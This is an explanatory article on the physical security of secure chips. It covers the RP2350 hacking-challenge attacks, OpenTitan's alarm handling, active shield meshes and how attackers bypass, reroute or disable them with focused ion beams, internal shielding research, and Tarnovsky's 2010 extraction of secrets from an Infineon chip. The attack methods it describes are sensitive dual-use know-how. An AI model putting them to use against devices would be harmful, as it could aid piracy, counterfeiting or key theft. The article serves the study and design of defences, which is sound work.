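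Aedan Cullen disturbed a separate power supply that feeds the one-time-programmable memory and that the glitch detectors do not monitor. Raspberry Pi had anticipated power faults there and added another check. Just before or after reading an important setting, the chip reads a word with a known value, and a wrong value reveals a fault. But when the memory loses power, it can keep returning the last word it read. Cullen timed the fault so that the last word read was the known word. The check passed, and the chip used the known word in place of its real security settings.

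Marius Muench glitched the supply that the detectors monitor, making the processor skip an instruction and run unauthorised code. The detectors were calibrated for a 150-megahertz clock, but the start-up software that Muench attacked runs from a slower one. A slower clock gives signals more time to arrive, which probably left the detectors with too much margin to detect the glitch.

IOActive's winning attack bypassed the sensors with a technique that needs no power on the chip. The team imaged the memory with a focused ion beam and inferred the stored data from differences in brightness. The method revealed only whether at least one bit in each neighbouring pair was a 1. Raspberry Pi therefore recommended storing each secret bit as a pair, either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, because the two look the same in such an image.

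The company released a corrected version of the chip, called A4, in July 2025. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, A4 fixes the weaknesses in the start-up software that Muench, Courdesses and Hextree had used, and changes the circuits around the memory to stop Cullen's attack. The weakness that IOActive found remains. The announcement mentions no change to the glitch detectors, although Raspberry Pi had said in January that it now considered them less effective than it had before. The company had also underestimated how cheaply an attacker could build a laser system.

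The contest shows why sensors need good coverage of both the die and the time it is running. More detectors would cover more of the die, but each one uses area and power, and manufacturers seldom publish how much. Nordic Semiconductor tells customers to turn off a chip's voltage glitch detectors when they are not in use to save power, and an attack during that time goes undetected. The processor in the 1994 patent reads its sensors at pseudo-random moments, so an attacker cannot easily time a disturbance to fall between two readings.

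### What an alarm triggers

The mildest response is a reset, which clears the processor's working state and restarts the chip. The RP2350 responds this way. A false alarm then interrupts the user only briefly, but an attacker can try again as often as necessary. IOActive's result of under six hours depends on these repeated attempts. If every failed attempt had raised an alarm, and the chip had locked itself permanently at the tenth alarm, the chance of success would have been about 1 in 60,000.

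To lock itself after a number of alarms, a chip has to keep count in memory that survives a loss of power. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned that a card draws a recognisable current when it prepares to write to this memory, so an attacker who monitors the current can cut the power before the count changes. The designer can instead have the card record an attempt before it begins and cancel the entry if everything ends normally, but then a customer who pulls the card out of the reader too early also leaves an entry.

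Erasing the keys or permanently disabling the chip ends the attack on that chip. After a false alarm, either response also destroys the device for an honest owner, unless the manufacturer can load new keys. Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, notes that natural faults are hard to distinguish from malicious ones, which makes it difficult to choose the right response at run time. For example, a failing power supply and a glitch attack can produce the same sensor reading. Many designs therefore escalate their response in steps.

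OpenTitan is a good example because its documentation is public. It is an open-source security chip that checks that a larger device starts only with authorised software. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that the first version, made by Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebooks, and that it expected to use the chip in its data centres later that year.

OpenTitan's *Interface Signals* lists 11 alarms from the chip's sensor block. Their sources include an active shield, a clock glitch detector, a voltage glitch detector and a temperature sensor. Each alarm has two wires that normally carry opposite values, and a change on either wire raises the alarm. Software can classify an alarm as recoverable or fatal. The chip records a recoverable alarm and acknowledges it, which stops the signal. It never acknowledges a fatal alarm, so the signal repeats until the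 chip takes some action, according to OpenTitan.

All alarms on the chip go to a central circuit called the alert handler, which sorts them into four classes. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* gives two ways in which a class can trigger a response. Either the number of alarms passes a set limit, or the software fails to deal with an alarm in time. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module*, the response in the first chips has four steps:

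1. The alert handler interrupts the processor, so that software can react.
2. The chip wipes its secrets.
3. The chip enters a "virtual scrap" state, in which its cryptographic circuits stop working.
4. The chip resets.

The suggested settings for serious alarms allow ten clock cycles for each of the two middle steps, so an attacker has very little time to interfere.

The alert handler also tests its own connections. At random intervals it sends a request to one of the circuits that can raise an alarm and treats a missing reply as an alarm, which makes it harder to silence a sensor by cutting its wire. The documentation says these tests happen every few microseconds, but its other figures suggest an average of about 31,000 clock cycles between tests, or 0.3 milliseconds at the chip's top speed of 100 megahertz. There are 64 alarm connections, and every second test goes to a response circuit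 instead, so each alarm connection would wait at least 40 milliseconds on average. An ion beam edit takes much longer than that, but a glitch is much shorter.

How strictly the chip responds depends heavily on its settings. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* explains that all alarms are off at power-on, to prevent false alarms during start-up, and stay off until software configures them. The suggested settings for the first stage of start-up shut the chip down after memory errors or faults in the cryptographic circuits, but give no response to alarms from the sensor block. Later software can choose a stricter setting. This caution about false alarms carries a risk, because the RP2350 proved vulnerable during start-up.

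Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* reports that a German laboratory tested the finished chips with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The laboratory considers the design's security robust, but its published summary gives no results for individual sensors. The RP2350's detectors are cheaper and simpler, but there is more public information about how often they fail.

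### When the chip has no power

All of these responses need electricity, so a smartcard, which has no battery, cannot react while an attacker edits it with the power off. Low-power modes can also limit a chip's ability to react. Most of the defences in OpenTitan's sensor block stop working during deep sleep, according to its *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*.

A battery keeps the sensors working and makes erasure much easier if the keys are in static memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The alarm then only has to cut the memory's power, and an attacker who removes the battery also destroys the keys. A battery-backed module needs a low-temperature sensor because cooling the memory would slow the loss of its contents. Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended battery-backed memory for pay-TV and copy protection, and thought the smartcard format probably unsuitable for strong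 tamper resistance. However, a battery takes up space, and an honest owner loses the keys when it runs out.

A chip can record a focused ion beam attack even when it has no power. The beam's ions carry electric charge, and some of it collects on metal that the beam hits. *Circuit for a focused ion beam (FIB) sensor* proposes connecting a metal antenna to a memory cell that keeps its data without power. Charge from the beam changes the cell's contents, and the chip can read the change the next time it starts. An IBM patent, *Doped implant monitoring for microchip tamper detection* (Bartley, Becker and colleagues, 2012), uses specially treated material inside the chip to collect the charge. *On charge sensors for FIB attack detection* (Helfmeier, Boit and Kerst, 2012) also discusses sensors of this kind.

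The small charge that the antenna collects can drain away through the circuit that reads and resets its memory cell before it alters the cell. *Circuit for focused ion beam sensor* (2003), the European application for the antenna design, describes a capacitor between the cell and this circuit to prevent the loss. Charge from the factory's processing steps could also change the cell, so the manufacturer would have to reset it before delivery. An antenna can only record a beam that deposits charge on it or close by, so an edit elsewhere on the die may leave no trace.

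A charge sensor is useful only if the chip reads it before using its secrets, and the same is true of a mesh on a card without a battery. Under OpenTitan's specification, the start-up code should check every alarm from the sensor block before handing over to the next stage of software. For each alarm, the manufacturer can choose whether the chip ignores it, clears it and continues, records it and halts, or halts at once. This check can find lasting damage, such as a cut mesh wire or an altered memory cell, but it cannot detect that the package was open under a bright lamp the day before. It also relies on circuits that the attacker may have edited while the chip was off.

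## Passing between mesh wires, rerouting them or disabling the alarm

A start-up check detects a damaged mesh only if both a wire is still cut when the chip powers up and the checking circuits still work. Attackers with an ion beam can avoid leaving a cut or interfere with the check. In a bypass attack, they reach the target through the gap between two mesh wires and leave the mesh working. In a reroute attack, they give the mesh signals a new path and then remove part of the mesh. In a disabling attack, they change the circuit that checks the mesh or acts on its alarm, so that cuts trigger no response.

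### How the cost of an attack adds up

The 2019 paper in which Wang and colleagues compared mesh layouts also proposes a way to judge these attacks together. They divide a probing attack into four steps: working out the layout, finding the target wire on an intact chip, reaching it, and reading its signal. For each step, the designer lists the known techniques and estimates how long each one takes. An attacker with every tool will choose the fastest technique at each step, so the total time is:

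T = t(layout) + t(finding) + min[t(bypass), t(reroute), t(disable), t(back side)] + t(reading)

To assess a less well-equipped attacker, the designer removes the techniques that need tools this attacker lacks and adds up the times again.

The minimum in the formula limits what a better mesh can achieve. Suppose bypassing a mesh takes 2 days, rerouting it takes 10, disabling it takes 15, and the attacker cannot use the back side. A finer mesh that makes bypassing impossible adds only 8 days, because the attacker switches to rerouting. Making rerouting impossible as well adds another 5 days. After that, no change to the mesh wires helps, because the attacker can still disable the alarm in 15 days.

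Wang and colleagues argue that delaying an attack can defeat even an attacker with unlimited resources, because passwords change and products go out of use. This argument is less reassuring for a key that stays in a chip for the chip's whole life.

Their measures cover only bypassing and rerouting. They left disabling the alarm and back-side attacks for later work, so a chip that scores well may still be inexpensive to attack.

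### Bypassing the mesh

The aspect ratio of a hole is its depth divided by its diameter. A beam that can mill holes with an aspect ratio of 10 can reach a wire 5 micrometres down through a hole 0.5 micrometres across. The hole has to fit between two mesh wires with room to spare, because the attacker will fill it with metal to bring the signal to the surface, and metal too close to a mesh wire can short-circuit it or slow its signal. The spare room also allows for mesh wires that may be slightly wider than designed.

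Wang and colleagues express these constraints as a limit on the beam's aspect ratio:

R = D / (P − W − 2M − 2S)

D is the depth from the mesh to the target wire. P is the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring mesh wires, and W is the width of a wire, so P − W is the gap. M is a margin for manufacturing variation and S is the clearance between the hole and a wire. M and S each count twice because there is a wire on each side of the hole. The denominator is therefore the diameter of the widest hole that fits, and the mesh stops beams whose aspect ratio is below R.

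For example, let D be 5, P 2, W 0.8, M 0.08 and S 0.2, all in micrometres. The widest hole that fits is 0.64 micrometres across, so R is about 7.8. A beam that can cut holes with an aspect ratio of 10 needs a width of only 0.5 micrometres, so it gets through. Halving every dimension except the depth shrinks the widest hole to 0.32 micrometres and raises R to about 15.6, which stops this beam. Burying the target wire 7 micrometres down under the original mesh also stops it, because R is then about 10.9.

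Wang and colleagues consider a value of 10 high enough for the near future. Ion beams can mill narrower holes than this, but filling them with metal is difficult.

An attacker can make room for a wider hole by shaving one of the neighbouring mesh wires, which only an analog shield might detect. In the example, thinning that wire from 0.8 to 0.5 micrometres widens the largest possible hole to 0.94 micrometres and lowers the limit to about 5.3. The attacker then has to insulate the shaved wire from the metal in the hole, which takes extra time.

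The formula also shows why the top metal layer, the usual place for a mesh, is a poor one. In the 32-nanometre design library that Wang and colleagues used, the pitch of the top layer, layer 9, is four times that of layer 6. The table gives the limits they calculated for a mesh in a single layer:

| Layer of the target wire | Mesh in layer 9 (top) | Mesh in layer 6 | Mesh in layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
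| 1 (lowest) | 3.3 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.6 | none |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | none |

Even for the deepest wires, the top-layer mesh stops only beams with an aspect ratio below 3.3. In a 90-nanometre library, which is closer to smartcard technology, the limit is 2.1. A lower mesh has finer wires but is closer to the target wires, so the best layer depends on where those wires run.

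Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues, in *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* (2016), found a similar weakness in a simulated layout of OpenSPARC T1, an open-source processor core. They placed a mesh in the top layer, with wires 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart, and looked at the 128 longest signal paths below it. Against a beam with an aspect ratio of 5, the mesh failed to protect only 1.5% of the wire segments. It failed to protect 46% at a ratio of 8, and all of them at 9 or above.

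### Exposed area

The limit R shows whether a hole can fit between the mesh wires, but not how much of the target wire the attacker can reach. Wang and colleagues measure this with the exposed area, the part of a wire on which an attacker can centre a hole without disturbing the wires above it. For each wire above the target, software marks the surrounding zone that the hole's centre must avoid. Any area of the target wire left unmarked is exposed, unless it is too small for a reliable electrical contact.

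Ordinary wires also reduce the exposed area, because cutting them may stop the chip from working properly, so a wire in a low layer has some protection even without a mesh. On the OpenSPARC core without a mesh, 89% of the area of the long wires was exposed, versus 82% for wires that stayed in the lowest four layers. The small difference suggests that moving secrets to lower layers is not enough on its own.

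Long wires also give an attacker more places to choose from. An attacker needs only one suitable spot to read a signal, so halving a wire's exposed area may not make the attack much harder. Removing the last exposed spot makes a bigger difference, which is why some later studies also count the wires with no exposed area.

### Tilted holes

These calculations assume that the attacker mills straight down. A tilted hole enters the top of a mesh wire at one point and leaves the bottom at another. It removes the full thickness of the metal only where the two openings overlap, so it is less likely to sever the wire. Shi and colleagues calculated that the best tilt narrows the severed region by about 8% for a beam with an aspect ratio of 5 and by 12.5% for a ratio of 10.

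Shi, Wang and colleagues showed in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Vulnerability of Active Shields to Tilted Microprobing Attacks* (2018) that tilting the ion beam across the mesh wires shrinks the hole's footprint, while tilting it along the wires enlarges it. With two crossed layers, a tilt across the wires of one layer runs along the wires of the other, so the attacker loses at least part of the advantage.

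A designer could compensate for a 12.5% smaller footprint by tightening the mesh slightly. But tilting also lets the attacker reach target wires directly under a mesh wire, where a vertical hole would cut the mesh. The exposed area for vertical holes therefore probably underestimates the area an attacker can reach.

A mesh can also help an attacker find the target. If its wires run in the same direction as the wiring below, the attacker can use them as reference lines for positioning the beam. Shi and colleagues mention laying the mesh at 45 degrees to the other wiring to prevent this.

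### Rerouting the mesh

If no hole fits between the wires, the attacker can reroute them with metal bridges. Every point on a mesh wire carries practically the same voltage at any moment, so a bridge between two points on the same wire keeps the signal intact when the section between them is cut. Rerouting does not need a beam with a high aspect ratio, because the attacker can open as large a window as needed.

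Wang and colleagues measure the difficulty by the length of new trace that the attacker has to add. They count in pitches and ask how much work it takes to clear a square window in the mesh. On a mesh made of a single winding wire, a window of 3 by 3 pitches takes two traces with a total length of two pitches. On a mesh of parallel wires with separate signals, the same window takes three traces, six vias and 14 pitches. (Their general formula gives 18 pitches for this case, so the count is approximate.)

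The gap grows with the width of the window, n. On the winding mesh, each bridge only joins two neighbouring bends, so the total length grows in proportion to n. On the parallel mesh, the n separate detours also get longer as the window widens, so their total length grows with n². For a window 10 pitches wide, the formulas give 5 pitches of new trace on the winding mesh and 230 on the parallel one.

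A second layer makes the work about five times as long. The window in the upper layer has to be twice as wide as the one in the lower layer, which roughly quadruples the length of trace, and the lower window adds the original length again. For the window of 10 pitches, the total length is 1,190.

The main defences against rerouting are independent wires and a second layer. An analog shield has a better chance of detecting a long detour, because new metal of a different length and shape changes the delay.

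Their count assumes a perfectly regular mesh. *Detour-RS*, a later software framework for the same problem, calculates detours on an actual chip layout, where crowding forces some mesh wires away from their ideal positions. It also keeps new traces and vias a minimum distance apart and prevents traces in the same layer from crossing. When an attacker wants to expose several wires on one chip, the detours can obstruct one another. Accounting for this increased the required trace length by nearly 50%. Two layers were still better than one, and crossed layers were still better than parallel ones.

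### Disabling the alarm

A mesh may have hundreds of wires, but the comparator reduces their signals to a single result, alarm or no alarm. Shi and colleagues point out that an attacker can use an ion beam to fix this result permanently at "no alarm", so that damage to the mesh goes undetected. The attacker can also edit the circuit that responds to the alarm, or use a laser to force a false value while the check runs. Published attacks on commercial chips have used both methods.

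The number of edits needed to disable the alarm does not depend on how fine the mesh is or how unpredictable its bits are, but the attacker must do more reverse engineering to understand the shield's own circuits. Shi and colleagues compared four published designs: an analog shield, the random active shield, the cryptographically secure shield and the probe attempt detector. They credited the random and cryptographic shields with some protection against bypassing and rerouting, but credited none of the four with protection against disabling or back-side attacks.

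One defence is to have several comparators check the mesh separately, each with its own alarm line and its own way of stopping the chip, so that the attacker has to edit all of them. If each edit succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that ten all succeed is 35%. An attacker with a supply of identical chips would need about three chips on average, so this redundancy helps most when chips are expensive or hard to get. It fails if all the alarm lines lead to one reset circuit, because the attacker can edit that circuit instead. OpenTitan sends each alarm over two wires in opposite states and randomly tests each connection, which makes it harder to silence a sensor by cutting a single wire or holding it at a fixed value.

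An alarm line near the surface is easy to edit, so Shi and colleagues suggest burying the control and alarm wires under the chip's ordinary signal wires. The attacker would then have to work out which signal wires they can cut without losing the information they want. A mesh above the alarm line is less useful on a chip without a battery, because the attacker can finish editing the line before switching the chip on.

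### Nine meshes on a simulated chip

Wang and colleagues simulated a system-on-chip from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that contains a processor, a signal processor, an encryption core and the buses that connect them. They assumed that the attacker knows the complete layout and has a focused ion beam with an aspect ratio of up to 10.

The study covered three groups of target wires. The first carries the encryption key inside the core, and the second is a 32-bit data bus between the processor and the core. The third carries an obfuscation key, a secret value the processor needs to work correctly. Designers use such keys to stop a factory from making and selling extra copies of a chip.

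The data bus was the most exposed to bypassing. Its wires are long, and more than half of their length runs in the top three layers, where few other wires cover them. The encryption key wires are the shortest and run mostly in lower layers, so they had the least exposed area.

Unlike bypassing, rerouting was easier against the key wires than against the data bus. The data bus extends over a large part of the chip, so an attacker must divert many mesh wires to clear the mesh above it. The key wires occupy a small region, which takes much less work to uncover. Shortening the key wires to protect them against bypassing therefore makes it easier to clear the mesh above them.

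The nine meshes included four in a single layer, three with two crossed layers and two with offset parallel layers. The table shows how much new trace an attacker would need under four of them:

| Mesh | To uncover the encryption key wires | To uncover the data bus |
|---|---|---|
| Single, layer 9 (top) | 24 mm | 436 mm |
| Single, layer 6 | 93 mm | 1,739 mm |
| Offset parallel, layers 6 and 8 | 233 mm | 4,347 mm |
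| Crossed, layers 6 and 7 | 279 mm | 5,217 mm |

These lengths are for clearing the mesh above all the wires in a group. An attacker needs only one opening per wire, so the lengths are useful for comparing meshes but greatly overstate the work in a real attack.

The crossed mesh in layers 6 and 7, which left the least area exposed to bypassing, was also the hardest to reroute. It keeps the fine pitch of layer 6, whereas the offset mesh has to double that pitch. Adding the second crossed layer tripled the trace length instead of increasing it fivefold, because the wires in layer 7 are twice as far apart as those in layer 6.

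Even this two-layer mesh left considerable area exposed, because a single mesh in layer 6 stops only beams with an aspect ratio below 3.6 from reaching wires in layer 4, and the assumed attacker has a ratio of 10. The second layer covers parts of the gaps, but a narrow hole still fits through the remaining openings.

Using an inner layer also creates a practical problem, because a dense mesh covering the whole chip in layer 6 would cut off the layers above it from the transistors below. Shi and colleagues noted this in 2016 and suggested covering only the sensitive parts of the chip and building the mesh from wires the chip needs anyway.

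### Internal shielding

*A Physical Design Flow Against Front-Side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) turned this suggestion into an automated design method. The method uses some of the chip's ordinary signals as mesh signals and routes them above the wires that need protection, so the chip needs no separate pattern generator and the rest of the mesh's layer stays free.

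The designer first tells the software which wires carry secrets. Other wires can reveal the same secrets, so the software looks for those too. For example, an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If one input is a key bit and the attacker can hold the other at 0, the output equals the key bit. The software gives each wire a score:

score = L / (C + 1), where L = B / 2^(B − 1)

B is the number of secret bits combined in the wire's signal, and L measures how much the signal reveals about them. C measures how hard it is for the attacker to set the other inputs so that the secret passes through. A wire that carries a single key bit directly scores 1. If the bit first passes through a gate whose other input the attacker can easily set, the score is 0.5. Wang and colleagues protected wires with scores down to 0.125, which usually covers two gates beyond the key. They protected 384 wires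 in a core for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, and 200 in a core for DES.

The score covers only information that passes through simple logic. An attacker may also recover a key by mathematically analyzing intermediate results, and the designer has to manually add the wires that carry those results.

The software then chooses the mesh signals. They must not carry secrets, must change often, and should be 0 and 1 about equally often, so that an attacker cannot replace them with a constant. They must also be hard for the attacker to control and have enough timing slack for a longer path. In the AES core, 136 signals met these conditions, and the design used 64 of them.

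Finally, the software moves the gates connected to the sensitive wires into one rectangular block, with the comparator beside it. The mesh signals cross above the block from one side to the other, in layer 6 or in layers 6 and 8. The sensitive wires and a reference copy of the mesh signals stay in layer 4 or below. The comparator also lies under the mesh, because an attacker who controls it can disable the shield.

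### How well internal shielding works

The paper reports that internal shielding removed all the exposed area of the sensitive wires in both cores for beams with an aspect ratio of up to about 5. At a ratio of 10, which the paper also treats as within an attacker's reach, the exposed area fell to 5% or less with one mesh layer and to 2% or less with two. With two layers, half of the sensitive wires in the AES core and 60% of those in the DES core had no exposed spot, about five times as many as without a shield.

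Wang and colleagues argue that if an attacker reads only part of a key, the rest would still be exponentially difficult to find, but how much this helps depends on the key's length. If the attacker can read half of a 128-bit AES key, 2⁶⁴ possibilities remain, or about 18 billion billion. If they can read 40% of a 56-bit DES key, about 17 billion remain, and an ordinary computer can try them all. These examples assume the key wires are as well protected as sensitive wires in general.

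The basic version with one mesh layer increased area, power and signal delay by less than 3% per core, and the variants with a second layer or more protected wires stayed below 6%. The increase would be smaller as a share of a whole chip. For comparison, the researchers added a conventional top-layer mesh with a cipher-based pattern generator to each core. It increased area, power and wiring by about 400% and still left about 40% of the area exposed. The 400% figure overstates the increase for a whole chip, which would need only one generator.

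All of these figures come from simulated layouts and depend on what the researchers assume about detection. In an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, Wang, Shi and colleagues assumed that the comparator detects an attack only if a mesh wire is completely cut. Under that assumption, internal shielding reduced the exposed area at the highest aspect ratio by 78% for AES and 55% for DES. The later paper assumes that an attacker must also stay a safe distance away from the mesh wires, which raises the calculated limit for a mesh in layer 6 above a wire in layer 4 from 1.6 to 3.6. Part of the improvement between the two papers therefore probably comes from assuming a more cautious attacker. Someone willing to damage a few chips could risk milling closer to the wires.

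The earlier paper also reports overheads that the later paper's headline figures do not include. Wiring increased by 17% for AES and 40% for DES, and the DES core used 15% more power.

When ordinary signals serve as mesh signals, their values depend on what the chip is doing, so an attacker who controls the chip's inputs may also be able to predict some of them. The selection rules reduce this risk, but they do not make the signals as unpredictable as a cipher's output. An attacker can still reroute the mesh, although the wires above it make it harder to reach.

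### Later versions

The original method used parallel mesh wires, which left it vulnerable to holes milled at an angle. So in *iPROBE-O* (2022), Gao and Forte crossed the two mesh layers. They also left space between the protected block and the gates that drive the mesh, to make the wiring less crowded. More space improved coverage but increased the cost. In simulations of four encryption cores, the method reduced the exposed area by up to 80%.

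Gao and Forte highlight that timing and area overheads stayed below 3%. In their detailed results, power use rose by 5% to 14% and wiring by 19% to 28%. Crossed layers add only slightly more overhead than parallel ones, so crossing the layers seems sensible on a chip that can accommodate internal shielding.

Gao, Rahman and colleagues, in *iPROBE* (2023), added a mesh below the sensitive wires to protect against attacks through the back of the chip. Besides running simulations, they had a 65-nanometre test chip made with one ordinary AES core and one protected core. They used an ion beam to reach the same wires in both cores from the front, then compared electron microscope images with the design. The protected core had less exposed area. This is good evidence that the calculated geometry applies to a real chip, but weaker evidence about the alarm, because exposed area does not show whether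 an attacker could disable the comparator.

*A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a lower-overhead method that needs no mesh signals or comparators. It moves sensitive wires to lower layers and widens ordinary wires above them, using layout software that chipmakers already have. In tests on 12 benchmark circuits in a 45-nanometre library, a combined measure of power, speed, area and wiring quality worsened by at most 0.64%. The exposure score, which covers probing and fault attacks from the front, fell by 25% at best and by less than 1% at worst. Designers could use the method on chips with no room for a mesh, but a determined attacker would still find exposed wires on most of them.

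### Making one probe useless

A designer can also assume that the attacker will reach a wire and make sure that it reveals nothing. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Ishai, Sahai and Wagner that splits each secret bit x into t + 1 bits:

x = r₁ ⊕ r₂ ⊕ … ⊕ r₍t+1₎

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, so x is 1 when an odd number of the bits on the right are 1. All but one of these bits are random, and the last is chosen so that the XOR of them all equals x. An attacker who reads any t of them learns nothing about x. The circuit calculates with the split bits throughout, so the attacker needs t + 1 probes in the same clock cycle.

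The internal shielding paper estimates that an attacker with an ion beam can typically use no more than eight probes at once, so t would have to be at least 8 to keep such an attacker out. The extra area grows with the square of t, so protecting against eight probes takes about 16 times as much extra area as protecting against two. Gao and Forte note that splitting the bits also helps against attacks that infer secrets from power consumption.

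The method also depends on its random bits. If an attacker edits the generator to always produce the same values, the split no longer hides the secret, and a single probe may be enough to read it.

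## Public attacks on commercial secure chips, and how certifiers rate them

Simulated attacks on meshes greatly outnumber published attacks on commercial chips. Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer who ran the security consultancy Flylogic, carried out the best-documented real attack. At the Black Hat DC conference in February 2010, he explained how he had read the secrets in the SLE 66 family of security chips, made by the German company Infineon.

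### The chip and its defences

Many business computers used a chip from this family as their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores encryption keys, such as those for disks encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker. The Associated Press report *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) cites an estimate that up to 100 million computers and servers had a TPM, and describes Infineon as the top maker. Satellite television equipment, smartphones and the Xbox 360 contained chips of the same design. Tarnovsky said the attack would let someone pirate satellite channels, or sell Xbox accessories without paying Microsoft a licence fee.

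A mesh in the top metal layer covered the chip. *Security Failures In Secure Devices* (Tarnovsky, 2008) had described the mesh on one version, the SLE 66P, as four conductors above three ordinary metal layers. Infineon advertised that its TPM sent a continuous stream of random data over the chip's surface. The chip also had light sensors and software traps, and Tarnovsky told Robertson that it was "like a ticking time bomb if you don't do something right".

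The chip kept its stored code and data encrypted. But its processor core could only run unencrypted instructions, so a circuit decrypted them shortly before they reached the core. Anyone who could make contact with the data bus wires between this circuit and the core could read everything that passed over them.

### The attack

The fullest account of Tarnovsky's attack is Redmond Magazine's conference report, *Black Hat*. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each, took some apart and photographed each layer, then combined the images in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. He also mapped the mesh circuits and found a way to bridge them so that he could open holes 3 micrometres across. The attack required a focused ion beam workstation to change the chip's wiring. He then placed fine needles on the unencrypted part of the data bus and recorded the data it carried while the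 chip ran.

The project took six months. According to IOActive's later post *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), about four of those months went into problems that arise with any chip whose features are smaller than 200 nanometres, such as powering the chip inside the ion beam machine and coping with the electrical load of the needles. Analysing this particular chip took about two months. Someone who had already solved the general problems could therefore attack a new chip much faster. But Tarnovsky had spent ten years at NDS, a pay-TV security company, where his work included fighting piracy, so a beginner would probably need more than six months.

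Once the method worked, Tarnovsky could reach the core of another chip and read its data in six or seven hours. He said he had read almost all the code in a TPM, and data from the licensing chips used in products such as the Xbox 360. He also said he could get every key on the chips. He still had unanswered questions about how they worked.

Tarnovsky did not show that the attack worked on other makers' chips, and he told Robertson he could not be sure it would. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reports that Tarnovsky believed similar attacks were possible but had not tried them. The 2011 post lists chip families from Atmel, NXP and STMicroelectronics to which the same techniques apply, but it describes no attack on any of them.

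### Conflicting accounts

Reports of the talk differ on the time, the cost and the mesh. One report, *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010) by the news site The H, also covers an interview with Infineon by The H's partner site, heise Security.

| Account | Time | Cost | Treatment of the mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redmond Magazine | 6 months | About $200,000 for the work, at commercial rates | Mapped and bridged |
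| Robertson | 6 months | Not given | Layers of mesh removed |
| Wilson | About 9 months | $350 an hour for microscope time | Left undisturbed |
| *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* | Nearly 6 months | About $200,000 of laboratory equipment | Not described |

The six-month figure is the most reliable, because the 2011 post confirms it. The $200,000 could be the price of a laboratory or of the whole job. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* also gives a figure of $70,000, but this is the price of an electron microscope, which several reports confuse with the ion beam machine. The hourly rate matters more for someone repeating the attack. Even if all seven hours were machine time at $350 an hour, each further chip would cost about $2,450.

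In the slides for *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), Tarnovsky gives a general method for attacking secure chips but doesn't make clear how he dealt with the mesh, noting only that getting past one "most likely requires FIB edits". The recorded talk may explain what he did. A reader's comment on Hackaday's *TPM crytography cracked* (2010) links to audio and video of it in the conference archive.

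Tarnovsky most likely used a reroute attack, because the bridges in Redmond Magazine's account would serve that purpose. A hole 3 micrometres across would not fit between the wires of many meshes. The 2011 post also mentions that it is difficult to cut out metal layers without causing short circuits. Wilson's statement that the mesh stayed undisturbed may only mean that the alarm never went off, especially as Wilson also mentions a "bridge map". Robertson's version fits the sample chips that Tarnovsky took apart to study their layout, since removing the mesh from a working chip would have broken its circuits.

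This mesh has only four conductors, so each has to wind back and forth over the chip many times. It would therefore have had much the same weakness to rerouting as a single winding wire.

It is also unclear what the chip did when its mesh broke. Redmond Magazine reported that a break would disable the chip and make it useless, but the 2011 post lists as one of the chip's weaknesses that there was no penalty for opening the shield. Both could be true if the chip stopped working while the mesh was broken but erased nothing. In that case, an attacker could repair a failed edit and try again on the same chip.

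### Infineon's reply

Infineon told Robertson that it had known this type of attack was possible when it tested the chips. The company said independent tests had found that the attack required so much skill that it was unlikely to affect many users. Peter Laackmann, responsible for product security in Infineon's chip card business, told heise Security that the company's own researchers had successfully carried out such an attack quite some time before. Tarnovsky, however, told Wilson that Infineon initially called the attack impossible and went quiet after he sent video and some of the extracted code.

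Joerg Borchert, a vice president at Infineon, called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". This is a fair point about a TPM that holds only its own computer's keys, but a much weaker one about a chip that shares its secret with a whole product line, as pay-TV cards often did. Redmond Magazine also noted that someone with the manufacturer's code could use it to make counterfeit chips.

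The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, called the attack exceedingly difficult to replicate in the real world and added that it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible. Infineon's TPM had Common Criteria certification and British government approval, as Electronic Specifier reported in *Infineon's TPM security chips are first to receive global TCG and Common Criteria certification*. A buyer could easily have taken these to mean stronger protection than the Trusted Computing Group was now describing.

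### Other public attacks

Tarnovsky's 2008 talk covered many more products in less detail. It traced four generations of meshes on smartcard chips from STMicroelectronics (ST):

| Generation | Layout | What feeds the monitored wire | Result of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grounded metal plane with holes | No monitored wire | None |
| 2 | Winding wire | Chip's supply voltage | Processor stops |
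| 3 | Winding wire | Chip's supply voltage | Chip erases its rewritable memory |
| 4 | Winding wire | A circuit on the opposite side of the chip | Chip erases its rewritable memory |

An attacker could open the first mesh without the chip detecting it. The next two meshes respond to a break, but their wire always carries the supply voltage, which is available all over the chip, so an attacker who cuts the wire could connect the loose end to the nearest power line. The fourth generation makes this harder by feeding the wire from a separate circuit. The slides do not show whether Tarnovsky bypassed, rerouted or disabled any of the three later meshes.

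They also don't explain how he got past the mesh on the SLE 66P, although they mark where its unencrypted data bus runs. They end with the claim that hackers had compromised every standard secure chip made up to that time, and support it with chip photographs and short descriptions for about a dozen products, many of which had no mesh.

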